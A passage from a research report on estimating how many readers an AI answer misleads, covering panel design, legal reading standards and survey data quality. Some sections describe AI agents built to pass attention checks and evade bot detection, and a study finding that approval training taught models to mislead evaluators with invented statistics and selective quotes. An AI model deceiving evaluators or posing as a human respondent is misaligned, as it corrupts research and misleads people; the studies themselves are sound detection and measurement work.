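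Investigators can measure the effect of incomplete reading by randomly assigning panel members to two groups. The first group must read the answer before going on. The second sees it in a working copy of the chatbot and can leave at any time. In the example above, 8 percent of the first group and 19 percent of the second would misread the answer. With 300 people in each group, the 11-point difference would have a margin of error of about 5 points either way. A higher rate in the second group suggests that people are missing the correction, and the company can move it earlier in the answer. If the rate is higher in the first group, people in the second are probably missing the claim.

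Free readers may still behave unnaturally if they know the study is about the answer. An incidental task gives them another reason to use the chatbot. For example, investigators could ask people to use it to plan a week's shopping for an uncle on a fixed budget. The uncle's short profile would mention his weak kidneys among other details, such as his dislike of fish, and the salt answer would be one of several that people came across. Investigators would check whether the substitute ended up in the basket before asking any questions about it. This shows what people do with an answer as well as what they believe, although they may take less care over an invented uncle than over themselves. Afterwards, investigators should tell everyone the truth about salt substitutes, since some participants may have bad kidneys themselves.

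The questions should also come as a surprise, because people who expect a quiz will read to prepare for it. The surprise works only once per person, since anyone who has just answered questions about one chatbot answer will read the next more carefully. A study of 30 answers therefore needs many more people than it would if each person could read several. Here again, the questions should cover what readers believe as well as what the answer mentioned, because a reader can forget a sentence and keep the belief it gave them. If the interview comes a day later, some of the wrong answers will come from people who read the warning and forgot it. Forgetting affects what people take away, but moving the warning to the top may not prevent it.

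When a company has records of how long users keep an answer on the screen, investigators can show it to panel members for the same lengths of time. They should copy the whole spread of times, because an average can hide the users who leave early. Suppose half of users leave a 100-word answer after 5 seconds and half after 45. An adult reads very roughly four words a second, so if every panel member got the average of 25 seconds, nearly all of them could reach a warning in the last sentence, and the misreading rate might be close to that of a panel made to read the text. Instead, half the panel should get 5 seconds, enough to read about 20 words, and half should get 45.

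Even matching the panel's reading time to that of ordinary readers is imperfect. A window can stay open while nobody is reading it, and a visible countdown may make people rush through the text from the top when they would normally jump around. Letting people close the answer themselves, and recording when they do, avoids the countdown.

Investigators also have to decide whether panel members may reread the text while they answer. If they may, people asked about kidneys will search for the word "kidney", and some who had skipped the warning will find it, which hides the misreading the panel was meant to detect. If they may not, the interview partly tests memory. Outside the study, a chatbot conversation usually stays available while people decide what to buy, but someone who has left a search page may not return to it. One compromise is to let people reread the text freely until the first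 question appears, and then remove it. Another is to let a random half of the panel reread it while answering. The difference between the halves then shows how many people could have corrected themselves if something had prompted them to check.

### How far must a reasonable consumer scroll?

Even a perfect estimate of the field rate may differ from the rate that counts in court, because judges decide how much a reasonable person should have read. The online retailer Quince shows a struck-through "traditional retail" price on its product pages and, further down, a "Beyond Compare" table comparing its products with competitors'. According to The Fashion Law's *Quince Faces Amended Lawsuit Over "Luxury for Less" Pricing Claims*, shoppers who sued under California law objected that the "Add to Cart" button was near the struck-through price while the table was buried below. They said this led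 buyers to rely on the "first and most powerful anchor" for the product's value.

The parties also disagreed about what the higher price means. According to The Fashion Law's *Quince Says Plaintiffs Have the Wrong Read on Its "Traditional Retail" Pricing*, the shoppers alleged that people take it as a sign of a real markdown, or of quality and value comparable to more expensive goods. Quince replied that it was only comparing its prices with those of higher-priced products sold through traditional shops. Two residents of Washington, D.C., sued the company separately under the District's consumer protection law (*Andrews v Quince complaint*, 2026).

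Quince has now defeated a consumer suit over the comparison. According to a headline on Tushnet's blog, "reasonable consumers must scroll a bit to understand" it. A rule like that changes which readers count. Suppose a court went further and held that a reasonable user reads the whole of a chatbot's answer. In the example with the 19 percent field rate, the court would disregard the half who skim, and the rate among the rest would be 8 percent. The forced panel would have measured the rate the court wanted, even though 15 of every 19 people who held the false belief were skimmers. If the court kept the skimmers in the total but didn't count them as misled, the rate would be only 4 percent.

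Further reading can excuse a misleading claim only if it would correct the reader's mistake. In *Beats plausibly deceived consumers with Android feature claims*, Tushnet describes a July 2026 ruling about headphones on Amazon. The product page advertised "the same seamless compatibility" on Apple and Android devices and a spatial audio feature that, the buyer alleged, didn't work on Android. The federal court in northern California let part of the case proceed and held that deception was plausible even if the buyer should have looked further. A separate graphic listed features that worked on both systems, but a reader might not take the list as complete. The page's answer to a question about spatial audio didn't mention that Android users couldn't have it, and a disclaimer elsewhere was almost illegible. Someone who read everything could still have come away with the false belief, so even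 a panel made to read the whole page might have detected it.

Courts differ in how much they expect buyers to read. The Barilla court told sellers that they "may rely on their back and side labels to clear up misunderstandings" unless the front label is unambiguously deceptive. In her account of an October 2026 ruling on fossil fuel advertising, Tushnet mentions an older New York standard that protects buyers who "do not stop to analyze but are governed by appearances and general impressions", which comes close to describing people who skim. New York City's claims failed even under this standard, because the court thought nearly everyone knows that burning petrol contributes to climate change.

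How far people scroll is a question of fact that investigators can measure. In a case under Washington State law, the Ninth Circuit (2026) similarly treated an advertisement's meaning to an ordinary consumer as a question of fact, and its deceptiveness as ultimately a question of law. But judges often settle the factual part by looking at the page themselves. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a contract case decided in May 2026, the Eleventh Circuit majority held that a website had not bound a user to its terms of service. The dissenting judge thought a reasonably prudent person could not miss the underlined link to those terms directly beneath the buttons. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *11th Circuit Rejects TOS Formation*, remarks that neither side had any empirical support for its view of what a reasonable consumer would think. A panel left to use the page as they pleased could have shown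 how many people noticed the link.

Because no single misreading rate will suit all these rules, investigators should publish the rate for each way of reading, along with the share of users who read that way. A court that expects people to read to the end can then exclude those who stopped early, and a company that wants to protect those readers can see how common they are.

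## Who sits on an online panel, and are they all human?

A misreading rate describes the people who answered the questions, so it depends on how they were recruited. For a *probability panel*, a research organization draws home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, and invites only the people it reaches this way. An *opt-in panel* accepts volunteers, usually people who want to earn money from surveys. Academic researchers often recruit such volunteers through crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which pay people for small online tasks.

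Both kinds of panel leave out some readers. A probability panel misses people with no fixed address and everyone who ignores the invitation. It also leans towards people who are comfortable online, because most members answer online. Some panels interview members by telephone or other offline means, but usually only about 5 percent of them or fewer, according to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023). An opt-in panel misses everyone who has never thought of taking surveys for money. A 74-year-old woman who asks her phone a health question once a month might well read the salt answer, but she is unlikely to have a Prolific account.

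In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center (2023) gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults from three probability panels and three opt-in sources. On average, the opt-in samples were about twice as far from benchmark figures as the probability samples. Pew runs a probability panel itself. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of sample, however, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a useful sign of accurate data. Random invitations do lose much of their value if most people decline them, but the opt-in samples still did worse in 2021.

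### What weighting can repair

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced panel by *weighting*, counting some people's answers more heavily than others'. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. If people over 65 make up 20 percent of those who ask a chatbot about blood pressure but only 5 percent of the panel, each older member counts as four people and each younger member as 0.84. If 30 percent of the older members and 10 percent of the younger ones misread the answer, the raw misreading rate is 11 percent and the weighted rate is 14 percent. The weighted rate is correct if the older members read like older users in general.

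That condition fails for people who rarely go online. Suppose they make up 10 percent of the answer's readers, and 40 percent of them misread it, compared with 12 percent of everyone else. The true misreading rate is then 14.8 percent. A panel that includes none of them would give an estimate of 12 percent, and weighting couldn't correct it because there would be no one in the group to weight. A panel of 300 might include six of them. Each would have to count as five people, so one changed answer would move the estimate by 1.7 points. Those six also chose to join an online panel, and probably read screens more easily than the people they represent. If only 20 percent of such panel members misread the answer, the weighted estimate would be 12.8 percent, two points below the true rate.

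The 2021 comparison is a fair test of this limit because Pew Research Center weighted all six samples on 12 variables, including how often people use the internet. The opt-in samples still had larger errors. Langer Research Associates (2026) lists eight studies in which statistical adjustment did not consistently make opt-in surveys more accurate. Pew also weights its American Trends Panel, a common benchmark for simulated respondents.

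People who never go online matter less here than in an election poll, since they don't read chatbot answers. The concern is people who go online occasionally and accept the first answer they see.

### Practised readers and careless ones

Weighting also can't correct for habits that panel members pick up from taking surveys. Someone who has lost a payment for missing an instruction learns to look for the sentence that the next question will be about. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) found that crowdworkers' experience affected how well they judged whether statements were true, and that their judgements improved over time. Judging statements differs from reading advice, but the same practice would probably help people notice a warning about kidneys.

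If 15 percent of ordinary readers misread an answer but only 7 percent of practised readers do, the misreading rate in a panel split evenly between them is 11 percent. Subtracting the rate of false belief among people who read a control text doesn't remove this bias. If 5 percent of ordinary readers and 3 percent of practised readers hold the false belief after reading the control, the panel's net misreading rate is 11 − 4 = 7 points, compared with 15 − 5 = 10 points for ordinary readers alone.

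Careless answering usually raises the raw figure instead. An earlier Pew study found that 4 to 7 percent of opt-in respondents gave untruthful or illogical answers, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*. The psychologist Justin Sulik expects 5 to 10 percent of the data to be junk, depending on the platform, as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

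Take a panel in which 6 percent of people answer at random, and a question with four options, one of which is the false belief. A quarter of the random answers land on it. If *m* is the misreading rate among everyone else, then

observed rate = 0.94 × *m* + 0.06 × 25%

and the last term adds 1.5 percentage points whatever the text says. A true rate of 10 percent appears as 10.9, and 15 appears as 15.6. If 5 percent of attentive readers hold the false belief after the control text, the control group shows 6.2 percent. Subtracting it from 15.6 gives 9.4 points, against a true difference of 10. The control has removed all of the 1.5 points. The remaining error comes from the 6 percent whose answers carry no information, and it makes the net rate slightly too low.

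The error is larger when careless people agree with everything, as some do hoping to qualify for more paid surveys. If people are asked whether they agree with the false statement and all of the careless 6 percent say yes, a true rate of 10 percent appears as 15.4 percent. This moves the raw figure from one rough legal threshold to above the other. The control group again removes the excess.

A control text does not correct for careless respondents when an investigator selects a rare group by asking people whether they belong to it. Suppose 3 percent of a panel have kidney disease, and the careless 6 percent answer the screening question by tossing a coin. Half of the careless respondents, another 3 percent of the panel, then claim to have the disease. They make up about half of the apparent patients, so a net rate of 20 points among real patients shrinks to about 10. Pew Research Center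 reports the same pattern in real surveys. Bogus respondents cause the largest errors in estimates of rare attitudes and behaviours, and in estimates for young and Hispanic adults, groups they disproportionately claim to belong to.

Pew Research Center (2026) tested trap questions, automated prescreening and matching people to voter records as ways to catch bogus respondents. Removing them reduced error on most measures, though no method was certain to work. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) warns that excluding people too strictly can also distort findings. On a comprehension panel, people who fail a check may be skimmers, who belong in the result, so investigators should test attention to the questionnaire and not to the text under study.

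### The agent that passed the attention checks

Since 2023, researchers have also had to ask whether a person wrote the answers. That year, Veselovsky and colleagues used a classifier and logged keystrokes to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of MTurk workers had used a language model to summarize a text. Xu and Malkin (2026) cite this estimate in *A Penny for Your Prompts* but object that summarizing is not typical of survey research. Workers can also get a summary from a chatbot with a single paste, so the figure probably overstates how many used one for ordinary questionnaires.

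Those workers still had to copy the text across by hand. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) describes an agent that answers surveys without a person. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by itself, and Westwood built this one from OpenAI's o4-mini and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, it received an invented identity with an age, income, education and home state, and it kept a record of its earlier answers. It paused as if reading, moved the mouse, and typed letter by letter with occasional mistakes.

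Westwood ran the agent 300 times on each of 20 standard attention checks, and it passed 99.8 percent of the 6,000 trials. He also gave it tasks that are easy for a language model and hard for a person, such as reciting the US Constitution. It declined 97.7 percent of them, as a person would. In a comprehension task, it read a short scenario about a disease outbreak and picked the right answer to a question about it. Attention checks therefore can't keep such an agent off a comprehension panel. Strict checks may even raise the share of responses that come from machines. If machines supply 10 percent of responses and the checks remove a fifth of the humans and none of the machines, that share rises to 12 percent.

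The experiment established what an agent can do in a survey run by the agent's own designer. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent would also have to open an account on a real platform, build up a credible history and avoid detection across many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can check the result. PNAS rejected their letter, and two of the five authors declared past or present ties to Prolific. Their distinction is still sound, and how common such agents are is a separate question that only measurements on real platforms can answer.

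### How common are machine answers?

The best measurement so far comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 12 detection tests into one survey and gave it to commercial AI agents, to respondents on seven platforms, and to 211 people they met in person. They needed the in-person group because failing a test is weak evidence that a respondent is a machine if real people often fail it too. Some tests wrongly flagged more than 16 percent of this group, while others caught almost no agents.

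Five tests distinguished people from AI agents well. One checked for implausibly fast, even or sparse typing. Another was a task that a model can do but few people can. Two used instructions in transparent text, which a program reads but a person doesn't see. The last was Google's reCAPTCHA. The researchers flagged anyone who failed at least one test, which included 2.4 percent of the in-person group and every agent working from simple instructions.

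Three other investigations looked for different signs of AI use. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a check for responses longer than the recorded keystrokes could have produced. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded and that used Prolific's own detection tool.

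| Measurement | Share flagged on MTurk | Share flagged elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | 83.7% | 8% (Prolific) |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, May–July 2025 | not tested | about 9% (Prolific) |
| Prolific's study, in Retraction Watch, 2026 | about 16% | under 1% (12 companies together) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 41.0% | 6.0% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |

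MTurk is the outlier wherever researchers tested it, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The other figures differ partly because researchers counted different behaviour. The keystroke counts may include a person who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into one box and clicks through the rest himself, even though he isn't an agent. Zhang and colleagues' 6 percent for Prolific represents 12 of 200 participants. That rate was not significantly higher than in the group they met in person, and some of the 12 may have been humans looking things up.

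The lowest figure needs the most caution. Prolific's tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but Westwood notes that outsiders can't test it and that the company has money at stake. Fully automated respondents are probably still uncommon on the better platforms, and a larger share, perhaps one in twelve, are probably people who have a chatbot do part of the work.

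Detection works best against agents whose makers don't know the tests. Zhang and colleagues asked six experts to build agents without seeing the survey, and detected every agent. A third of the runs went undetected when a person helped ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, through the survey. A seventh expert, who could practise on the tests, built an agent that was never detected. It took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 reward. That cost will no longer protect surveys if agents become cheaper, so the researchers advise changing the tests regularly.

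Analysing the wording of answers is a weaker defence. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that text detectors easily identify naive use of AI but do little better than chance when an agent imitates a whole respondent. Combining several behavioural traces improved detection.

The open question at the start of a comprehension interview makes people type, and the typing record is the strongest of Zhang and colleagues' tests. A panel that asks only closed questions lacks this evidence. Blocking copy and paste is less useful. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 29 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence.

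### When the human panel is partly a simulation

Machine answers can raise or lower a misreading rate. The people flagged in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, a very large gap. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4 percent of suspected AI users passed a comprehension check, compared with 90.9 percent of the rest, even though current chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the other questions. An investigator who knows only that 8 percent of a panel used AI therefore can't tell whether to adjust the result up or down.

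The agents that answer everything cause particular trouble when investigators use a human panel to check simulated readers, because they can make the simulation look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 percent of people misread the salt answer, but a simulation misses most of them and gives a figure of 4 percent, an error of 16 points. Suppose also that machines that give the same answers as the simulation supply 41 percent of the "human" responses, which is Zhang and colleagues' figure for MTurk taken at its worst. The panel's figure is then 0.59 × 20 + 0.41 × 4 = 13.4 percent, and the simulation appears to be off by only 9.4 points. With 10 percent machine answers, the panel's figure is 18.4 percent and the apparent error is 14.4 points.

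Machine answers pull a panel's result towards the simulation's, so the two methods agree more closely as more of the panel's answers come from machines. That agreement is no longer independent evidence, because similar models produced both the simulation and part of the panel's data. Random clicking also makes a panel less accurate, but it doesn't pull the result towards the simulation in particular.

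A probability panel is a safer check, since its members can't sign up at will or open extra accounts. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five bot accounts on opt-in surveys could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month, while one of its own panel members who let AI answer would earn about $22. Low pay discourages mass fraud, but it doesn't stop a genuine member from asking a chatbot what a paragraph means. Interviewing people in person or on a supervised video call also prevents most such chatbot use.

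Such interviews cost more per person, but a larger contaminated panel is no substitute. In the example with 41 percent machine answers, 3,000 responses would give an estimate of 13.4 percent, plus or minus about 1.2 points, a range that excludes the true value of 20 percent. Two hundred verified readers would give a wider margin of 5.5 points, but it would be centred on the true value.

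## What have human panels found about how people read AI answers?

Experiments have repeatedly found that people believe wrong AI answers. These experiments provide much less evidence on cases like the salt answer, in which every sentence is true. Many report only an average, such as readers' mean confidence, and not the share of readers the text misled.

### How reliable do readers think an answer is?

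Readers of a chatbot's answer form a belief about the subject and an impression of how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured that impression and compared it with how often the models were right. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific. Two models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, had answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, each participant read 40 of one model's answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

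The researchers also recorded the probability that each model assigned to its own answer, which chatbots don't normally display. For GPT-3.5, these probabilities differed from the true accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. Readers' estimates were off by 26 points, mostly because readers were too confident. Readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates favoured a randomly chosen right GPT-3.5 answer over a randomly chosen wrong one 59 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model's probabilities and 50 percent for a coin toss. On the trivia questions, readers' estimates were only slightly less accurate than the model's (17 points off, compared with 14), but readers were no better at spotting the wrong answers.

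In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and varied the length of the responses. Readers' confidence fell with each step down in stated certainty. Their confidence rose with length, from a bare statement of about 9 words to a short explanation and then to a long one, which for GPT-3.5 typically had 115 words. The extra words didn't help readers judge the answer, as their estimates favoured the right answer 54 percent of the time after long explanations and 57 percent after bare statements.

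Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its own probability, by keeping only the responses where the two matched. Readers' average error for GPT-3.5 fell from 26 points to 15. However, the researchers had chosen the cut-offs between "sure" and "not sure" to fit these same responses, which made the improvement look larger. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the error was 20 points. Better-matched hedges didn't help people answer the exam questions, because a reader who learns to doubt answer B still doesn't know whether A, C or D is right.

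On the exam questions, participants accepted about 78 percent of the models' wrong answers and about 86 percent of the right ones. The paper reports only averages, but these shares can be calculated from its figures because participants also chose an answer themselves after reading the model's. They chose the same answer as the model in 82 percent of responses. In the other 18 percent, the model was wrong 61 percent of the time, so people rejected a wrong answer in about 11 percent of all responses. The models were wrong in about 50.5 percent of all responses, which leaves about 39.5 percent in which people accepted a wrong answer, or 78 percent of the wrong answers. The same method gives 86 percent for the right answers.

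No control group answered these questions without a model. In earlier research that Steyvers and colleagues cite, people without specialist knowledge got 35 percent of similar questions right. If their errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 22 percent of people would pick any particular one, and the net effect of reading a wrong answer would be about 56 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because even without a model, people are likely to pick the model's wrong option more often than the other two.

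### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared a model before and after RLHF to test whether the training also makes its wrong answers more convincing.

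In the main test, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could consult the passage, and they saw the model's choice and its argument. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after it was trained for approval, readers accepted 41.0 percent of its wrong answers before training and 65.1 percent after. The training raised approval without making the model much more accurate. Readers said the trained model's arguments had invented statistics, selective quotations and fewer obvious contradictions. A model trained on correct answers instead of approval misled people far less often when it was wrong.

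Wen and colleagues also reported how many evaluators were affected, which is rare in this research. After the model was trained, 71 percent of the evaluators made more errors, so the effect didn't come from only a few of them. In a separate test with computer programs, nine of the ten student programmers made more errors. That panel was small, and both tests used small models from 2023.

In later experiments, researchers planted the errors or told the model what to argue. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), for example, one group used an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible wrong answers in the third. Such experiments can show how misleading answers affect readers, but not how often approval training still produces such answers in today's much larger models.

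### Hedges and mistaken verdicts

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) recruited 304 Americans through Prolific to test how tone affects belief (*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*). Each participant rated 24 statements from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response to each. Half the statements were factual claims and half were opinions. The responses gave little or much detail and had a hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly") tone. The AI's answers to the factual claims were always correct.

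Reading a correct answer reduced false beliefs but left many in place. Participants judged 63.3 percent of the factual claims correctly beforehand and 80.0 percent afterwards.

Across both kinds of statement, people moved an average of 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Most people moved between 0 and about 25 points, but a smaller group moved around 50 because they changed sides. The five-point gap between hedged and neutral responses could therefore mean that a few more people changed sides after neutral responses, rather than that everyone moved slightly further.

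People also moved away from the AI's position more often when its response was hedged (22.7 percent of trials) than when it was neutral (17.6 percent). For emphatic responses, the paper gives 45.1 percent in one place, but its counts work out to 17.5 percent.

The experiment also measured misreading directly by asking participants, after each response, which side it supported. With factual claims, they had to infer this. For instance, a response might say where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and participants had to work out whether that made the claim true. They named the wrong side in 712 of 7,296 trials, or 9.8 percent. Neither the tone nor the amount of detail made a significant difference.

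Some of these mistakes were probably careless clicks. If 6 percent of the answers were random, half of those would be wrong, accounting for 3 of the 9.8 points. But people who named the wrong side moved away from the AI's actual position in 75 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for the rest, which suggests that many had misread it. Wu and colleagues had also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right and who may have misread responses unusually often. Even if these people misread 40 percent of the responses, including them would only raise the rate to 10.7 percent.

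### Disclaimers and citations

Unlike a hedge, which applies to one answer, a disclaimer is a standard warning that appears with every answer. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine and AI. The disclaimer appeared at the top, at the end in plain or bold type, or not at all. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was in bold at the end, 3.26 when it was at the top, and 3.12 when there was none. No placement scored more than 0.3 points above the passages without a disclaimer, and the differences between the placements weren't statistically significant.

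Some participants said that an AI disclaimer made the system seem more honest, which would be an unwelcome effect for a warning. But the study is small and reports average ratings of trust and influence, so it can't show whether a disclaimer stops anyone from forming a particular false belief.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to check.

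Trust ratings are a poor measure of what readers come to believe from an AI answer. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), 4,927 Americans rated whether Google's AI Overviews seemed accurate, complete or biased. Someone could misunderstand an overview and still rate it as highly accurate. Another experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), used summaries that stressed either the harms or the benefits in a health debate. Readers trusted both kinds about equally, so we couldn't tell from their trust ratings which message they had taken away.

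### Overgeneral summaries and their readers

A summary can mislead by dropping the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 100 medical articles with summaries by language models and by people. The odds that an AI summary contained a generalized conclusion were 6.7 times the odds for the original article and 4.9 times the odds for a human-written summary. These ratios compare odds, not percentages. For example, if 20 percent of the articles contained such a conclusion, about 63 percent of the AI summaries would.

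Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a typical change, from "The treatment was effective in this study" to "The treatment is effective". Chin-Yee warned there that such changes can mislead readers. That is plausible, but these figures come from comparing texts and don't measure what readers understood.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that models introduced framing bias "to the user" in 21.86 percent of cases. The researchers measured this as a change in sentiment between a source and its summary, so the figure isn't the share of users whom the summaries misled. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) cites work in which AI-generated content changed people's purchases. That work shows an effect on readers, but people can change what they buy without believing anything false.

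*Generics in science communication* (2026) reports a study in which laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers rated how widely research findings apply. When the findings were in the general present tense ("is effective"), laypeople's ratings were on average 0.32 points higher than psychologists' and 0.48 points higher than biomedical researchers'. When the same kind of claim was in the past tense, both groups of scientists lowered their ratings more than laypeople did.

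This complicates the warning about AI summaries. If laypeople pay less attention to tense than scientists do, some of them would overgeneralize from the original wording too. Changing "was" to "is" would then add fewer new false beliefs among laypeople than among scientists, even if more laypeople held the false belief in total. Only a control group that read the original wording could show how many false beliefs the change added. The published comparisons are of average ratings, so they don't show how many people thought a treatment would work for patients the study didn't include.

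Simpler summaries can also help people. In *Can AI help people trust scientists?*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, a researcher describes an experiment in which people read short summaries of scientific papers. Those who read GPT-4's summaries understood the science better than those who read summaries by the papers' authors. This is consistent with Peters and Chin-Yee, because average comprehension can rise while some readers pick up an exaggerated conclusion.

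### Selective facts and leading questions

Persuasion studies come closest to testing how readers are affected when an AI leaves facts out. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models can talk people into believing conspiracy theories. The researchers had suggested that models might argue for false beliefs much as they do for true ones, by presenting many apparent facts. A model could persuade people using only true facts, by omitting those that count against the theory, but the overall result doesn't show that this happened. Arguing for a conclusion throughout a conversation is also a more extreme case than leaving a warning out of a health answer.

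A question can also imply something it doesn't state. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people watched a video of a robbery and then answered misleading questions about it. A chatbot might suggest, for instance, that one of the robbers had a tattoo. When a generative chatbot asked the questions, 36.4 percent of responses were false memories, compared with 26.8 percent for a chatbot with a fixed script and 21.6 percent for an ordinary survey with misleading questions.

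The generative chatbot's figure was nearly three times the control group's, so the control figure must have been a little over 12 percent and the net effect about 24 points. A week later, 36.8 percent of responses were still false. The chatbot also gave feedback that reinforced people's answers, so implication alone may not explain all of the difference.

### How large are the misled groups?

The table lists the shares reported for these experiments or calculated from their results. Each is a share of responses, and most people gave several.

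| What people read or heard | False response after it | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong exam answers, calculated from Steyvers and colleagues | about 78% | about 22%, if unaided errors are evenly spread | about 56 points |
| Wrong answers about a passage, after training on ratings of similar arguments (Wen and colleagues) | 65.1% | 41.0% before training | 24.1 points |
| The same task, after training on general chatbot preferences (Wen and colleagues) | 70.2% | 46.7% before training | 23.5 points |
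| Wrong computer programs (Wen and colleagues) | 47.9% | 29.6% before training | 18.3 points |
| Misleading questions from a generative chatbot (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*) | 36.4% | a little over 12% | about 24 points |
| AI responses for or against a claim (Wu and colleagues) | 9.8% | none | unknown |

In the first five rows, false responses are often a majority, and every difference is above the rough legal threshold of 15 percent. But the texts were wrong or the questions misleading, and the tasks in the first four rows were hard enough that readers had little chance of noticing the error unaided. These rates measure how often people accept an error they are shown, and they probably overstate how many people would misread an accurate answer that leaves something out.

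The 9.8 percent in the last row is more relevant to implied claims, because many of those readers had to infer the verdict. It is just below the lower legal threshold of 10 percent, but the study had no control, so we don't know how much would remain after subtracting a control rate.

It is also an average over the 2,160 different AI responses that Wu and colleagues prepared. Each response had only three or four readers on average, too few to tell which ones misled people. The average would be the same if a quarter of the responses misled 30 percent of their readers and the rest misled 3 percent, but hundreds of responses would then be well above the threshold.

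The published data from Steyvers and colleagues have the same limit. Anyone could use them to count how often people gave a wrong answer a high probability of being right, but in the first GPT-3.5 experiment, 41 people gave 1,640 estimates about 350 questions, an average of fewer than five per question.

Deception cases usually concern one particular text, but none of these experiments showed a single accurate but incomplete AI answer to several hundred people, showed a control text to several hundred others, and counted how many in each group held a particular false belief.

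## How does a language model play a survey respondent?

To simulate a survey respondent, an investigator gives a language model a description of a person, followed by a survey question. To simulate a reader, the investigator puts the text being tested between the description and the question. Repeating this with hundreds of descriptions produces a simulated panel, which could provide several hundred readers for every chatbot answer, as the human experiments did not.

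The setup can be very simple. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), the panel was a table of 500 rows, each with a gender, age band, US region and education level. A program turned each row into a prompt describing an American adult with those attributes, followed by the questions. If the model replied in an invalid format, the program asked again, up to twice.

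The table matches recorded totals for each attribute, but the program assigned the attributes independently of each other. The table therefore has the right number of older people and the right number of graduates, but not necessarily the right number of older graduates. If a program assigned age and kidney disease this way, 25-year-olds in the panel would have the disease as often as 75-year-olds.

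The last step is to weight the answers, as with a human panel. If *b* stands for a description, then

estimated share misled = sum over all *b* of P(misled | *b*) × P(*b*)

The model supplies P(misled | *b*), the chance that a person with description *b* is misled, and population statistics supply P(*b*), the share of readers who fit that description. Simulating more readers reduces the random variation in the model's rates, but if its rate for older people is wrong, simulating 10,000 readers won't correct it.

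This procedure goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the term "silicon sample" for a simulated panel. The researchers turned the records of participants in American national surveys into short first-person backstories and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, continue them, for example by completing a sentence about how the person voted. The people who wrote GPT-3's training text were not a representative set of Americans, but taking the backstories from a representative survey corrected that imbalance.

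The answers for each backstory still had to be right, a property that Argyle and colleagues called algorithmic fidelity. They proposed four tests of it: generated answers should be hard to tell from human ones, reveal the characteristics in the backstory, follow naturally from the backstory, and show the same relationships between characteristics and opinions as human data. A simulation could pass all four tests and still misestimate the size of a minority by several percentage points.

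### Describing the person

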